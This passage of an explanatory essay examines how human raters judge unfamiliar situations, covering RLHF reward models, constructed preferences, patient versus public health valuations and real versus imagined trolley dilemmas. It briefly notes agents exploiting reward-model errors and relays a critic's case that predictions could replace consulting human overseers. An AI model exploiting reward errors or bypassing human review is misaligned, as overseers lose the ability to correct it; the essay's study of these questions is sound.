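# Eliciting human evaluations of situations that no rater has experienced

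## Why ask people to judge situations nobody has been in

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. They show people examples of what a system has done, ask which is better, and adjust the system to do more of what people preferred. The people who give these judgments, called raters, can judge a summary of a news article well enough. Judging a situation they have never been in is harder, and judging one that nobody has been in is harder still. Psychologists, economists and philosophers studied versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, and most of the evidence comes from them.

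Suppose a woman has let an AI agent sell her bicycle. The agent haggled with a buyer's agent and closed the deal. She is now filling in a form about whether her agent acted well.

People have already been in roughly this position. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for staff in its San Francisco office, where its model Claude bought, sold and negotiated for them. Claude first interviewed the participants about their goods, target prices and preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). It made 186 deals for 69 employees, worth more than $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with different models, and people with more advanced agents got objectively better results. Those who did worse did not appear to notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal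 where AI agents represented employees* (2026). So the bicycle seller's satisfaction might be weak evidence of how well her agent did.

Researchers can measure part of what a user would miss when an agent bargains for her. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for such agents, has fixed rules for how the other side reacts to each disclosure, so its designers can calculate how much a user loses when her agent reveals her limit. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has an AI judge score an agent from 0 to 1 on whether it both got what the task needed and protected the user's bargaining position. Neither method can show whether she minds that her agent bluffed, or that it told a stranger's software she was moving house in a hurry, so somebody has to ask her.

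### From an answer to a training signal

Her answer matters beyond her own bicycle if a developer trains an AI system on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Leike and colleagues described for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of behaviour. A second algorithm then changes the agent by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. The changed agent produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

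The link between numbers and choices is a formula. If the two clips have predicted totals R₁ and R₂, the model takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If one clip scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Developers of language models use the same method with written answers instead of clips.

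A reward model reduces the amount of human feedback needed to train an agent. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model predicted the reward for the rest. People's choices constrain these predictions in situations similar to the ones they judged, but hardly constrain them in very different situations, where the model still produces a number. The agent's training makes this worse because it searches for behaviour with high predicted reward, including behaviour that the model overrates by mistake. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting such weaknesses in the reward model.

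That remedy works only if people can judge the new behaviour when they see it. They can judge a simulated robot doing a backflip, but it is doubtful that they can judge an agent bargaining in a market that did not exist last year. The 2017 method also left out of the data any pair that a rater marked as impossible to compare, so a rater who could not tell had no effect on the reward model.

A deeper worry is that a comparison records which option the rater chose but not why. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model given only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways people would endorse. If the bicycle seller preferred the agent that kept quiet about her move, she may have cared about privacy or only about the price. Her label would be the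 same either way, but the two reasons could lead her to different judgments in another unfamiliar case.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Some situations are new only to the person answering. A healthy rater has not lived on dialysis, for example, but many patients have. Other situations are new to everyone, such as an economy in which AI agents negotiate most deals, though people may eventually live in one and be able to report on it. No rater can ever experience a third kind, such as the world after their own death.

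Whether a rater's answer is good depends on its stability and its validity. Stability is how consistently a rater gives the same judgment when asked the same question again, and people often answer differently on different days. Validity is how well the judgment captures what the researcher wants to measure. A rater who always gives full marks to polite agents is perfectly stable, but her ratings are not valid if they are meant to reflect the concessions those agents made, because she overlooks them.

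Testing whether a judgment is valid usually requires a criterion, an outside fact to compare it with. Real behaviour can provide one, such as whether the seller uses the agent again with her own money at stake. Economists rely on this check because of hypothetical bias, the systematic gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do. A researcher can also ask people who have had the experience, or wait for later events, which might reveal that the buyer's agent took advantage of something the seller's agent let slip. The fourth check is to reword the question, or ask for a score where the researcher earlier asked for a choice, and see whether the ranking stays the same. This needs no outside fact, so it is always available. It can expose a bad answer, but it is the weakest of the four checks because a wrong answer can also be consistent.

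When a situation is new only to the rater, all four checks can in principle be used. When it is new to everyone, there are no experienced people to ask and no behaviour to observe until it exists, and later events come too late to help with the first decision. For situations nobody can ever experience, rewording the question is most of what remains, although people do act on such judgments when they write their wills. Nearly all the hard evidence therefore comes from situations that were new to the rater but familiar to somebody else. Applying its lessons to situations new to everyone is a reasonable inference, but raters could well do worse there, because they lack the kind of stories and advice that healthy people have about illness.

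### Found or made

Checking assumes that the rater already has a preference for the question to measure. The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that she always does. His 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic sides with the third, arguing that people often construct a preference while they answer, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

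Slovic's best-known evidence comes from the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered players two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players had to name the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the first put a higher price on the second. Slovic argues that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, whereas people who choose look more at the odds.

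The effect also appears outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. By the same mechanism, a rater who compares two negotiation transcripts and a rater who scores each of them out of ten may rank them in opposite orders, even if both are careful.

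A preference that people construct when asked may not last. Simon (2008) reports experiments in which people's preferences shifted as they made a decision and then returned to where they started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A training label collected at the moment of decision would record the shifted preference. In *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic make the general point that people use whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray."

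In 1979, the economists Charles Plott and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit the casino result. They used cash incentives and put economists in charge in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but the reversals still occurred. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences and discover them through practice, given enough incentive and experience. On this view, strange answers are errors that people make while they are inexperienced. Braga and Starmer (2005) explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* that, for surveys, this would leave the standard theory of preference intact and place the problem in the preferences people state.

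The evidence is mixed, and on balance it does not favour Plott. Slovic himself notes that two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the economist Robert Sugden (2024) recounts that he and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis on other departures from standard theory and found that these often persisted after repeated, paid practice. He also prints emails in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman takes a position between the two camps. Kahneman had noticed, informally, that people who give conflicting answers to two versions of a question can sometimes say which answer is more truly theirs. With other questions, they are dumbfounded and seem to have no preference left.

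For a wholly new situation, the dispute matters less than it first seems, because on either view a rater's first answer shouldn't be treated as a direct measurement. The answer is partly a product of the question if Slovic is right, and if Plott is right it comes from someone who has had no practice, in a situation where nobody else has had any either. Plott's view suggests giving raters practice with feedback, while Slovic's suggests taking responsibility for the design of the question. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, in which they argued that survey designers should work as architects rather than archaeologists.

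### When the experience changes the judge

Experiencing a situation may itself make someone a less reliable judge of it, according to the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul asks the reader to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful and that you cannot understand until you have done it. You cannot imagine the life in advance, and you have reason to distrust your friends because the bite may have changed what they want.

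Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it also changes something central in what she cares about. Paul thinks having a first child is often both. Someone deciding in the ordinary way would imagine each possible future, judge how good it would be for her, and weight these values by their probability. But she cannot imagine what the experience would be like, so she has no values to weight. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, points out that even if she could, she would still have to decide which preferences should count: those she had, those she has now, or those the experience will give her.

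An experience can change people's preferences, which undermines the check of comparing inexperienced raters with people who have had the experience. Suppose childless raters and parents disagree about how good parenthood is. The childless raters may have guessed wrong, or both groups may be right about their own preferences because parenthood changed what the parents prefer. Comparing their ratings cannot show which explanation is correct.

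In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply that Paul confuses knowing what an experience is like with knowing how good it is. Few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but everyone can tell that it is bad. They imagine a fairground closet that gives each visitor some extremely rare experience. If thousands have gone in and all of them say they greatly valued it, someone who has never been inside can sensibly expect to value it too. Besides testimony, they say, people can learn from how others behave and from experiences that partly resemble the new one.

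This seems right as an answer to the claim that nothing can be known beforehand. People are generally poor at predicting their own happiness, but apparently no worse at it when the event is transformative. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, found that people misjudged their happiness by almost the same margin for transformative events as for ordinary ones, though only four of the 48 studies concerned transformative events. But two of the three sources that Dougherty and colleagues offer depend on someone who has already had the experience, so only resemblance is left when a situation is new to everyone. Testimony also doesn't settle whose preferences should count when the experience has changed the people testifying.

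### Could a prediction replace the asking?

Some researchers on human oversight of AI hold that developers cannot rely only on a capable AI system to work out what people would want in completely new situations, because the values in question are people's to define. If no human would endorse an action even after careful thought under good conditions, then the action does not accord with human values, however sophisticated the system that chose it. On this view, raters can be hasty or confused, but developers should respond by consulting them better, with deliberation, varied expertise and perhaps help from AI, because raters are the only source of information about those values.

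A critic of this argument accepted that human values come from humans but denied that anyone has to keep asking them. People answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disown their answers on reflection, so there may be no fixed answer to elicit accurately. The critic would rather have AI systems learn an account of human values that tolerates this inconsistency. The critic also argued that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposals is a physical system like any other, so a good enough predictor could work out what it would decide. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet.

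The defenders asked how anyone would know that the predictor was accurate. This reply is especially strong for new situations, because the predictor has no record of past human verdicts on the same kind of case, so testing it has to start with asking people. But the reply is not enough to defend the committee. If Slovic is right, the committee's verdict depends partly on what the members read beforehand and how the chair put the question. Someone has to settle both before there is a single verdict to predict, just as someone has to settle them for a real meeting.

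## Illnesses valued by people who have never had them

Health services already spend public money according to judgments of this kind. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines are good value for England's National Health Service, so it has to compare cancer drugs that prolong life with migraine drugs that make life more bearable. It compares them using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. The fractions come from interviews with members of the public, most of whom have never had the health problems they judge.

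The raters have never had these illnesses, but patients are living with many of them, so researchers can compare the public's answers with the patients' own.

### Trading years of life for health

NICE's preferred measure of adult health is the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire with five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients mark one of five levels on each. Their answers form a code, from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst level on every dimension, so there are 3,125 possible health states. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels and 243 states.

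Researchers use a task called the time trade-off to measure how bad a state is, because the code does not show this. An interviewer asks a rater to imagine living in the described state for ten years and then dying, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until she finds the two equally good. If this happens at seven years, the state is worth 7/10, or 0.7. A rater who would give up only one of the ten years values it at 0.9.

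Raters consider some states worse than being dead, and these need a different question. In *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a British study of dementia, Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015) asked raters to compare death with ten years of life, the first part spent in the state and the rest in full health. If someone finds death exactly as good as six years ill followed by four years well, the four good years cancel out the six bad ones for that rater, which gives the state a value of −4/6, or about −0.67.

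A mistaken value can help or harm patients, depending on the treatment. Suppose a drug moves people from a state worth 0.7 to one worth 0.9 for ten years, a gain of 2 QALYs. If the first state is really worth 0.8, the gain is only 1 QALY and each QALY costs twice as much. But a drug that lets people live ten years longer in the first state would gain 8 QALYs instead of 7. So if the public thinks an illness is worse than patients do, using the public's values favours treatments that relieve the illness over treatments that help people live longer with it.

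No study asks people to value all 3,125 EQ-5D-5L health states. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) draws on interviews with 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states. Together they covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest, down to −0.567 for the worst. In much the same way, a reward model estimates how people would judge outputs they haven't rated.

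Some of the 3,125 health states may have nobody in them. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, counted 586 states among 8,600 people in three online surveys. They roughly estimated that finding 200 people in one of the rarer states would require screening a million. Official values therefore already cover states in which researchers would struggle to find a patient to ask.

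### A patient's own health and a described illness

Researchers can ask patients to value their own present health or to value the same description that the public reads. The common claim that patients give illness higher values than healthy people do rests mainly on patients valuing their own health. According to Brazier and colleagues, people with first-hand experience tend to give poor health higher values than the public does, and the gap is much larger when they value their own state.

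Patients also weigh the dimensions differently from the public. Brazier and colleagues describe a study in which 3,376 patients with eight conditions rated their own health. Anxiety and depression lowered their ratings more than the public's answers would have predicted, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In large Swedish and Chinese surveys, anxiety and depression also affected people's valuations of their own health more than any other dimension did. But pain does not always matter less to patients. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases* reports that chronically ill people in South Korea, unlike the general population, treated both pain and anxiety or depression as more serious than trouble with self-care or usual activities.

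Valuations by people who have an illness are a flawed standard for judging the valuations of people who have never had it. A woman who has had arthritis for twenty years must imagine full health, which may be as hard for her as imagining arthritis is for a healthy person. She must also imagine ten years without any change, followed by death. The sickest people seldom take part. Only 0.1% of the Swedish respondents reported the worst level of mobility, and 87% of the Chinese respondents reported no problems. If the people most severely affected by an illness are the least likely to answer, its average value will be too high.

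When patients and the public read the same descriptions, the differences become smaller and less regular. Rowen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which the two groups gave almost identical values overall. For Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, patients valued a severe state at 0.73 and the public at 0.65, but the two groups gave a mild state nearly the same value, at 0.87 and 0.88 (*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease*). In *Health state utilities associated with attributes of migraine preventive treatments*, 200 people with migraine and 200 members of the public valued 21 states, and no differences were significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Survivors of small thyroid cancers gave higher values than the public in *Differences in health state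 valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, but that paper also cites a study in which people with breast and colorectal cancer gave lower values than the public.

### The same cards in three tasks

How researchers ask a question can matter as much as whom they ask. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) gave 17 descriptions from the three-level questionnaire to 48 Dutch people with cancer, 27 with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the public. Everyone first ranked cards showing the descriptions from best to worst. They then spaced the cards along a 20-centimetre scale to show how much better one state was than another. Finally, they valued each state separately by time trade-off. The researchers had included each patient's own state among the cards without telling them.

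The three groups ranked the states in nearly the same order but placed them at moderately different points on the scale. In the time trade-off, patients gave higher values to almost every state. Having cancer added 0.07 to the value a person gave, and having arthritis added 0.12. On the scale, however, having cancer lowered the value by 0.05 and having arthritis raised it by only 0.01.

Krabbe and colleagues blame the task's use of time. Many people refuse to give up any life, whatever the illness. Ten years may also mean something different to patients in their sixties than to a public sample about 20 years younger. So the answers reflect what people think of their remaining years as well as what they think of the illness. It seems hard to predict the direction of the resulting error, because the meta-analysis that Rowen and colleagues cite found the opposite of the Dutch result. In studies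 that used the time trade-off for described states, patients gave lower values than the public.

The Dutch team conclude that researchers may interview the public instead of patients, provided they use simple comparisons across a wide range of states. This seems too strong. Some of the agreement in the rankings was to be expected, since anyone will rank a state with slight trouble walking above one with severe problems on every dimension. Rankings also do not show how far apart two states are, which NICE must know before it can value an improvement. Researchers can estimate these distances from people's choices, as a reward model does, but the Dutch study had too few patients to do this, so it could not test whether patients and the public would still agree.

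### When experience lowers the value

People with depression often rate it as worse than other people do. In *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?*, Papageorgiou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2015) asked 1,268 Dutch adults to value written vignettes of depression by time trade-off. A mild vignette included lines such as "You feel more down than usual and you don't enjoy things as usual." The 200 participants whose questionnaire scores suggested depression gave the mild states lower values than the other participants did.

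In a meta-analysis of vignette studies, *Time trade-off health state utility values for depression*, Balázs, Erdősi and colleagues (2022) also estimated that depressed raters valued the same descriptions 0.13 lower than other raters did. Changing the description from mild to severe depression lowered its value by 0.16, so whether the rater was depressed made almost as much difference as the severity of the depression described. The meta-analysis drew on work by Papageorgiou's team, so the two findings may not be independent.

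Depressed people may know something that others miss, or depression may make them judge everything more negatively, including vignettes. Papageorgiou and colleagues looked for bias on both sides by measuring stigma, empathy, beliefs about the illness, perfectionism, self-compassion and people's sense of control over their lives. None of these explained the gap between the two groups.

The dementia study is better evidence that the ill person's own state of mind is not the whole explanation. The 71 patients with mild dementia valued all eight states they considered lower than the public did, by between 0.13 and 0.27. Carers, who see the effects of dementia but do not have it, also gave lower values than the public, though they valued a slightly different set of states. Their average for the worst state was 0.05, compared with the public's 0.37.

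The patients' answers are harder to interpret because they valued even the state with no problems at 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the public. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a greater willingness to give up years of life, whatever state is described. The patients averaged 78 years old and the public sample 50, but Rowen and colleagues found that neither age nor other background differences accounted for the gap. Excluding people who might not have understood the task made no noticeable difference either.

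If patients are right about depression and dementia, the public's valuations understate the benefit of treating them. For many physical illnesses, the public's valuations would overstate the benefit of treatment. A health service therefore can't correct these valuations by adding the same amount to each.

### Why the answers differ

A card with five short phrases omits most of what a patient's life is like. The cancer patients in the Dutch study had received their diagnosis four to six weeks earlier and were waiting for surgery, yet 19 of the 48 had the code 11111, which stands for perfect health. Readers also interpret the wording differently. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) describes British focus groups in which one participant took "moderately anxious" to mean "very, very, very, very anxious" and another took it to mean not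 that anxious. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who read a question about walking and "just kind of took it as wheeling." Patients and the public can therefore give different values without disagreeing about what anyone's life is like.

Another cause is adaptation. People learn to use a stick or a wheelchair, replace football with a gentler sport, and may come to care about different things. Healthy raters tend to underestimate this. They also focus on the change in health, so someone asked to value ten years of blindness may mostly imagine the first few weeks.

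Patients may also use the scale differently. An older man who rates his health 80 out of 100 may mean that it is good for his age, and a patient may be comparing herself with other patients. Psychologists call such a change in a person's standard "response shift". A patient who has adapted really is better off than healthy people expect, whereas one whose standard has shifted may give a higher number even though her life has not improved. Brazier and colleagues doubt that researchers can remove response shift in practice.

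In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that repeatedly prompted them to report their mood over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected that being on dialysis would make them much less happy. These repeated reports are stronger evidence of adaptation than a single rating of one's health, but patients who are usually in a good mood may still dislike parts of dialysis and want a transplant.

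The dialysis study is part of research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and other psychologists argue that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, an error called the impact bias. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues found that young academics expected that being denied tenure would make them unhappy for years, but academics who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it.

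Part of the explanation may be a focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed students in California and the Midwest. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected Californians to be happier. People asked about life in a different place think of the weather, and raters given a card about an illness likewise think of the illness rather than friends, work and television.

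Critics think some of the impact bias comes from how psychologists measure it. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues pointed out that many studies ask people how they will feel about an event, but afterwards ask only how they feel in general. Someone can be miserable about an election result and still be having a pleasant day. When the researchers asked about the event both times, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. Adaptation also has limits. Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain for many years and found that those who became disabled had lasting drops in life satisfaction.

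The critics have probably shown that the typical error is smaller than the early studies suggested. There is good reason to expect some error for illness, but its size depends on the condition. Healthy people seem to underestimate how much patients adapt to dialysis, but may overestimate how much they adapt to depression.

### Learning from someone who has been there

People who are bad at imagining how an experience would feel might predict it better by asking someone who has had it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another female student had enjoyed meeting him. Those who had the other student's report predicted more accurately. A second experiment found the same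 for students' reactions to being judged by a peer. Even so, participants believed that information about the event would help them more than another person's reaction to it.

People in Powell and colleagues' focus groups were similarly reluctant to rely on others' reports. They generally thought patients' answers were more accurate than the public's, but many would not change their own answers after seeing what patients said.

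Members of the public often value illnesses differently after researchers give them richer information from patients. Brazier and colleagues cite a review of 14 attempts to inform raters, most of which used audio or video. In one study, raters gave arthritis a higher value after hearing recordings of people with rheumatoid arthritis explaining how they had adapted. Discussion without such information seems to have less effect. A panel of 15 people gave much the same values before and after discussing the health states. It is hard to tell whether the raters who changed their minds were better informed or had just copied the patients. The main sign of improvement is that their values moved closer to patients' values, which is an improvement only if the patients were right.

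Another person's report helps only if the listener would react in roughly the same way, and that is doubtful when the experience changes what people value. Nobody can give such a report about a situation that is new to everyone.

Researchers can still ask raters to think about how well they usually adapt. Brazier and colleagues report that people who did such an exercise before valuing paraplegia gave it higher values. The exercise could be useful for a wholly new situation because it doesn't require patients, but it cannot show how much adaptation to expect. If the situation turned out to resemble depression more than paraplegia, the exercise would move raters' values in the wrong direction.

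### Whose values should count

Researchers have argued for decades about whether to use patients' values or the public's. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, found arguments for one side or the other in 82 papers. Supporters of patients' values mostly argue that patients know what the illness is like. Supporters of the public's values reply that taxpayers fund the service and that patients have a stake in the result. An American expert panel argued in 1996 that people who do not know which illnesses they will get can judge more impartially. But the panel wanted those people to be "fully informed", and raters who are given only a five-line card describing the illness are not.

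Both sides cite adaptation. If someone in a wheelchair has found new skills and pleasures, her higher valuation reflects a better life. But she may also have lowered her expectations or forgotten what full health was like, and a health service that used her valuation would see less reason to treat her. Brazier and colleagues therefore regard the choice as a value judgment about which kinds of adaptation a society wants to count.

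The taxpayer argument justifies giving the public a say in how much to spend on relieving pain compared with prolonging life. But paying taxes doesn't make people good at judging how much a particular illness hurts, and in a time trade-off, raters have to combine both judgments in one number.

Powell and colleagues discussed the dispute with 30 members of the British public in six focus groups. Most were surprised that funding decisions rested on people imagining illnesses, and one compared it to asking people who had never driven a Porsche what driving one was like. Participants also worried about patients' vested interests, and several wanted to combine the public's answers with patients'. One suggested giving the public half the weight and splitting the rest between patients and carers. Participants thought researchers should inform the public without influencing it, which mostly meant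 presenting facts but not emotional appeals. However, just before the discussion, the researchers had shown them how far the public's expectations differed from patients' reports. They might have answered differently if they had first heard the case for asking taxpayers.

### What official value sets do now

Most agencies still prefer the public's values. Brazier and colleagues listed Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom among the countries whose guidelines preferred them as of 2017. But Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted patients' valuations of their own health, and Sweden's agency for medicines pricing preferred values from people who have the condition.

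NICE continued to use the public's valuations when it replaced its value set in 2026. The old set was based on interviews from the early 1990s and the three-level questionnaire. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) report in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that NICE switched to the new British set on 27 August. The new values give more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities than the old ones did. Patients' valuations of their own health in Sweden and China also give mood a large weight, so the public may have moved closer to patients on this point, but the change could equally come from the new questionnaire and interview method.

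Two recent samples of the public can also disagree. Researchers published a five-level value set for England in 2018, but NICE did not adopt it after an independent review criticised some of the interviews and the handling of inconsistent answers. The criticisms remain disputed. The worst state is worth −0.285 in the 2018 set and −0.567 in the new one. When Cheng and colleagues applied both sets to the same 7,169 people in England, the overall averages were almost equal, at 0.885 and 0.891. Among people who called their health very bad, the averages were 0.313 and 0.243. The two sets therefore differ most on severe illness, which few raters have experienced.

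Changing the value set can change which treatments look affordable. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the results of a study of 39 past funding decisions, which NICE commissioned before the switch. With the new values, the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for medicines that relieve other conditions without prolonging life, including treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) reports that the drug industry's British trade body assessed 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. The trade body's members sell those medicines, but NICE also acknowledged that the change could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions. NICE said it would not review existing recommendations solely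 because of the new values, so migraine drugs it has already approved may have faced an easier test than new ones will.

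## Moral dilemmas tested with real electric shocks

Health researchers can compare how healthy people imagine dialysis with the reports of people who are on it. Psychologists who study moral judgment can rarely make this kind of comparison, because very few people have had to choose which strangers get hurt. Some psychologists have therefore set up small versions of such choices in a laboratory, to compare what people say they would do with what they actually do.

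### The trolley and its scoring

The philosopher Philippa Foot described the first version of the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a later variant, the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

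Psychologists treat answers to such vignettes as data on moral preferences because the two options seem to match two theories of ethics. Utilitarians judge an act by its results, so they would sacrifice one person to save five. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if the results are better. Researchers can average a person's answers to ten vignettes to score how utilitarian that person is, and they have compared such scores with personality traits and the effects of brain damage. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected answers about self-driving cars from millions of people.

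The scoring depends on assumptions that psychologists rarely state. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, list three of them: people reason in only these two ways, each way always leads to its own particular choice, and nobody makes a mistake. If half the people in a study would pull the lever, psychologists usually conclude that half of them reasoned as utilitarians. But everyone in the study might have answered at random, or thought about something else, such as what a good person would do.

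### Six mice and a button

Researchers cannot hurt people without their consent, and using victims who had agreed to be hurt would change the dilemma, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. In an online questionnaire, 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium read ten vignettes. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for the others and, separately, how appropriate it would be to refrain.

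One or two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Fifteen of the 208 students never came and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, so 192 faced the real choice. Another 83 students answered the same ten vignettes, then read a description of the laboratory and said whether they would press the button.

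Of the students who read a description of the choice, 34% said they would let the five mice be shocked, but only 16% of those who faced it in the laboratory did so. The imagined answers were therefore a poor estimate of how often people would intervene.

Students' answers to the vignettes also did not predict who would press the real button. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of pressing rise when the utilitarian score rises by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means there is no link. It was 2.14 among students who imagined the laboratory and 1.35 among those who stood in it. The second ratio is too close to 1 to rule out chance. None of the researchers' personality measures, including empathy and psychopathy, predicted the real choice either.

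Students' answers to the vignettes did predict how they felt about choosing. Students with higher utilitarian scores reported less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner. This suggests the scores measured something real about people's attitudes to such choices.

The machine never shocked any mice, and the students may have suspected this. On average, they reported being 55% sure that no shock would come, though only 12 were completely sure. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable and that leaving out the most sceptical ones did not change the results. Even so, a student who thought a shock slightly less likely than not faced a milder dilemma than the one the researchers described.

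### How much the mouse experiment proves

The 2018 paper drew several published criticisms. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a link can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. They tested the difference directly and found no clear evidence that vignettes predicted imagined choices better than real ones, but their test had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

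Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings. The students had rated both options in each vignette, but the main analysis treated the two ratings as separate predictors. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to show which option each student preferred and by how much. This gave an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice, on the border of statistical significance. They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence of a link between the ratings and the real choice, but no evidence against one either.

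In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the experiment could not settle whether vignettes predict imagined choices better than real ones. They rejected the subtraction because it treats the two ratings as equally spread out, which they were not, and because it gives the same score to someone who likes both options and someone who likes neither. They also argued that a link too small to detect reliably would hardly change their view that vignettes have little value for predicting behaviour.

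That last argument goes too far. By Bostyn and Roets' own calculation, the laboratory sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74, so it could easily have missed one of 1.35 or 1.56. Each student also made only one yes-or-no choice, and only about 31 of the 192 held back, so the vignette scores had to pick out a small group defined by a single decision. One press of a button is an unreliable guide to a person, as is one vignette answer, which is why psychologists average ten vignettes.

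The gap in how often people acted is firmer evidence, since Evans and Brandt also found it in their own analysis. But it may not apply to other victims or harms. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe an earlier experiment of theirs that found the reverse. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children. When the meals were real, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants clicked. When the meals were imaginary, 91% and 73% said they would.

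Bostyn's team had argued that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and that students' empathy for mice had no effect on their choices. In reply to Colman's team, Bostyn and Roets pointed to other differences between the experiments. The children lost meals they would never have been offered without the research, so they were no worse off than before. The children were also on another continent, and the effect came weeks later. Any of these differences might explain the reversal. Since nobody has varied them one at a time, a researcher who knew only people's answers to imagined dilemmas could not say whether to adjust them up or down.

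### Doing and approving

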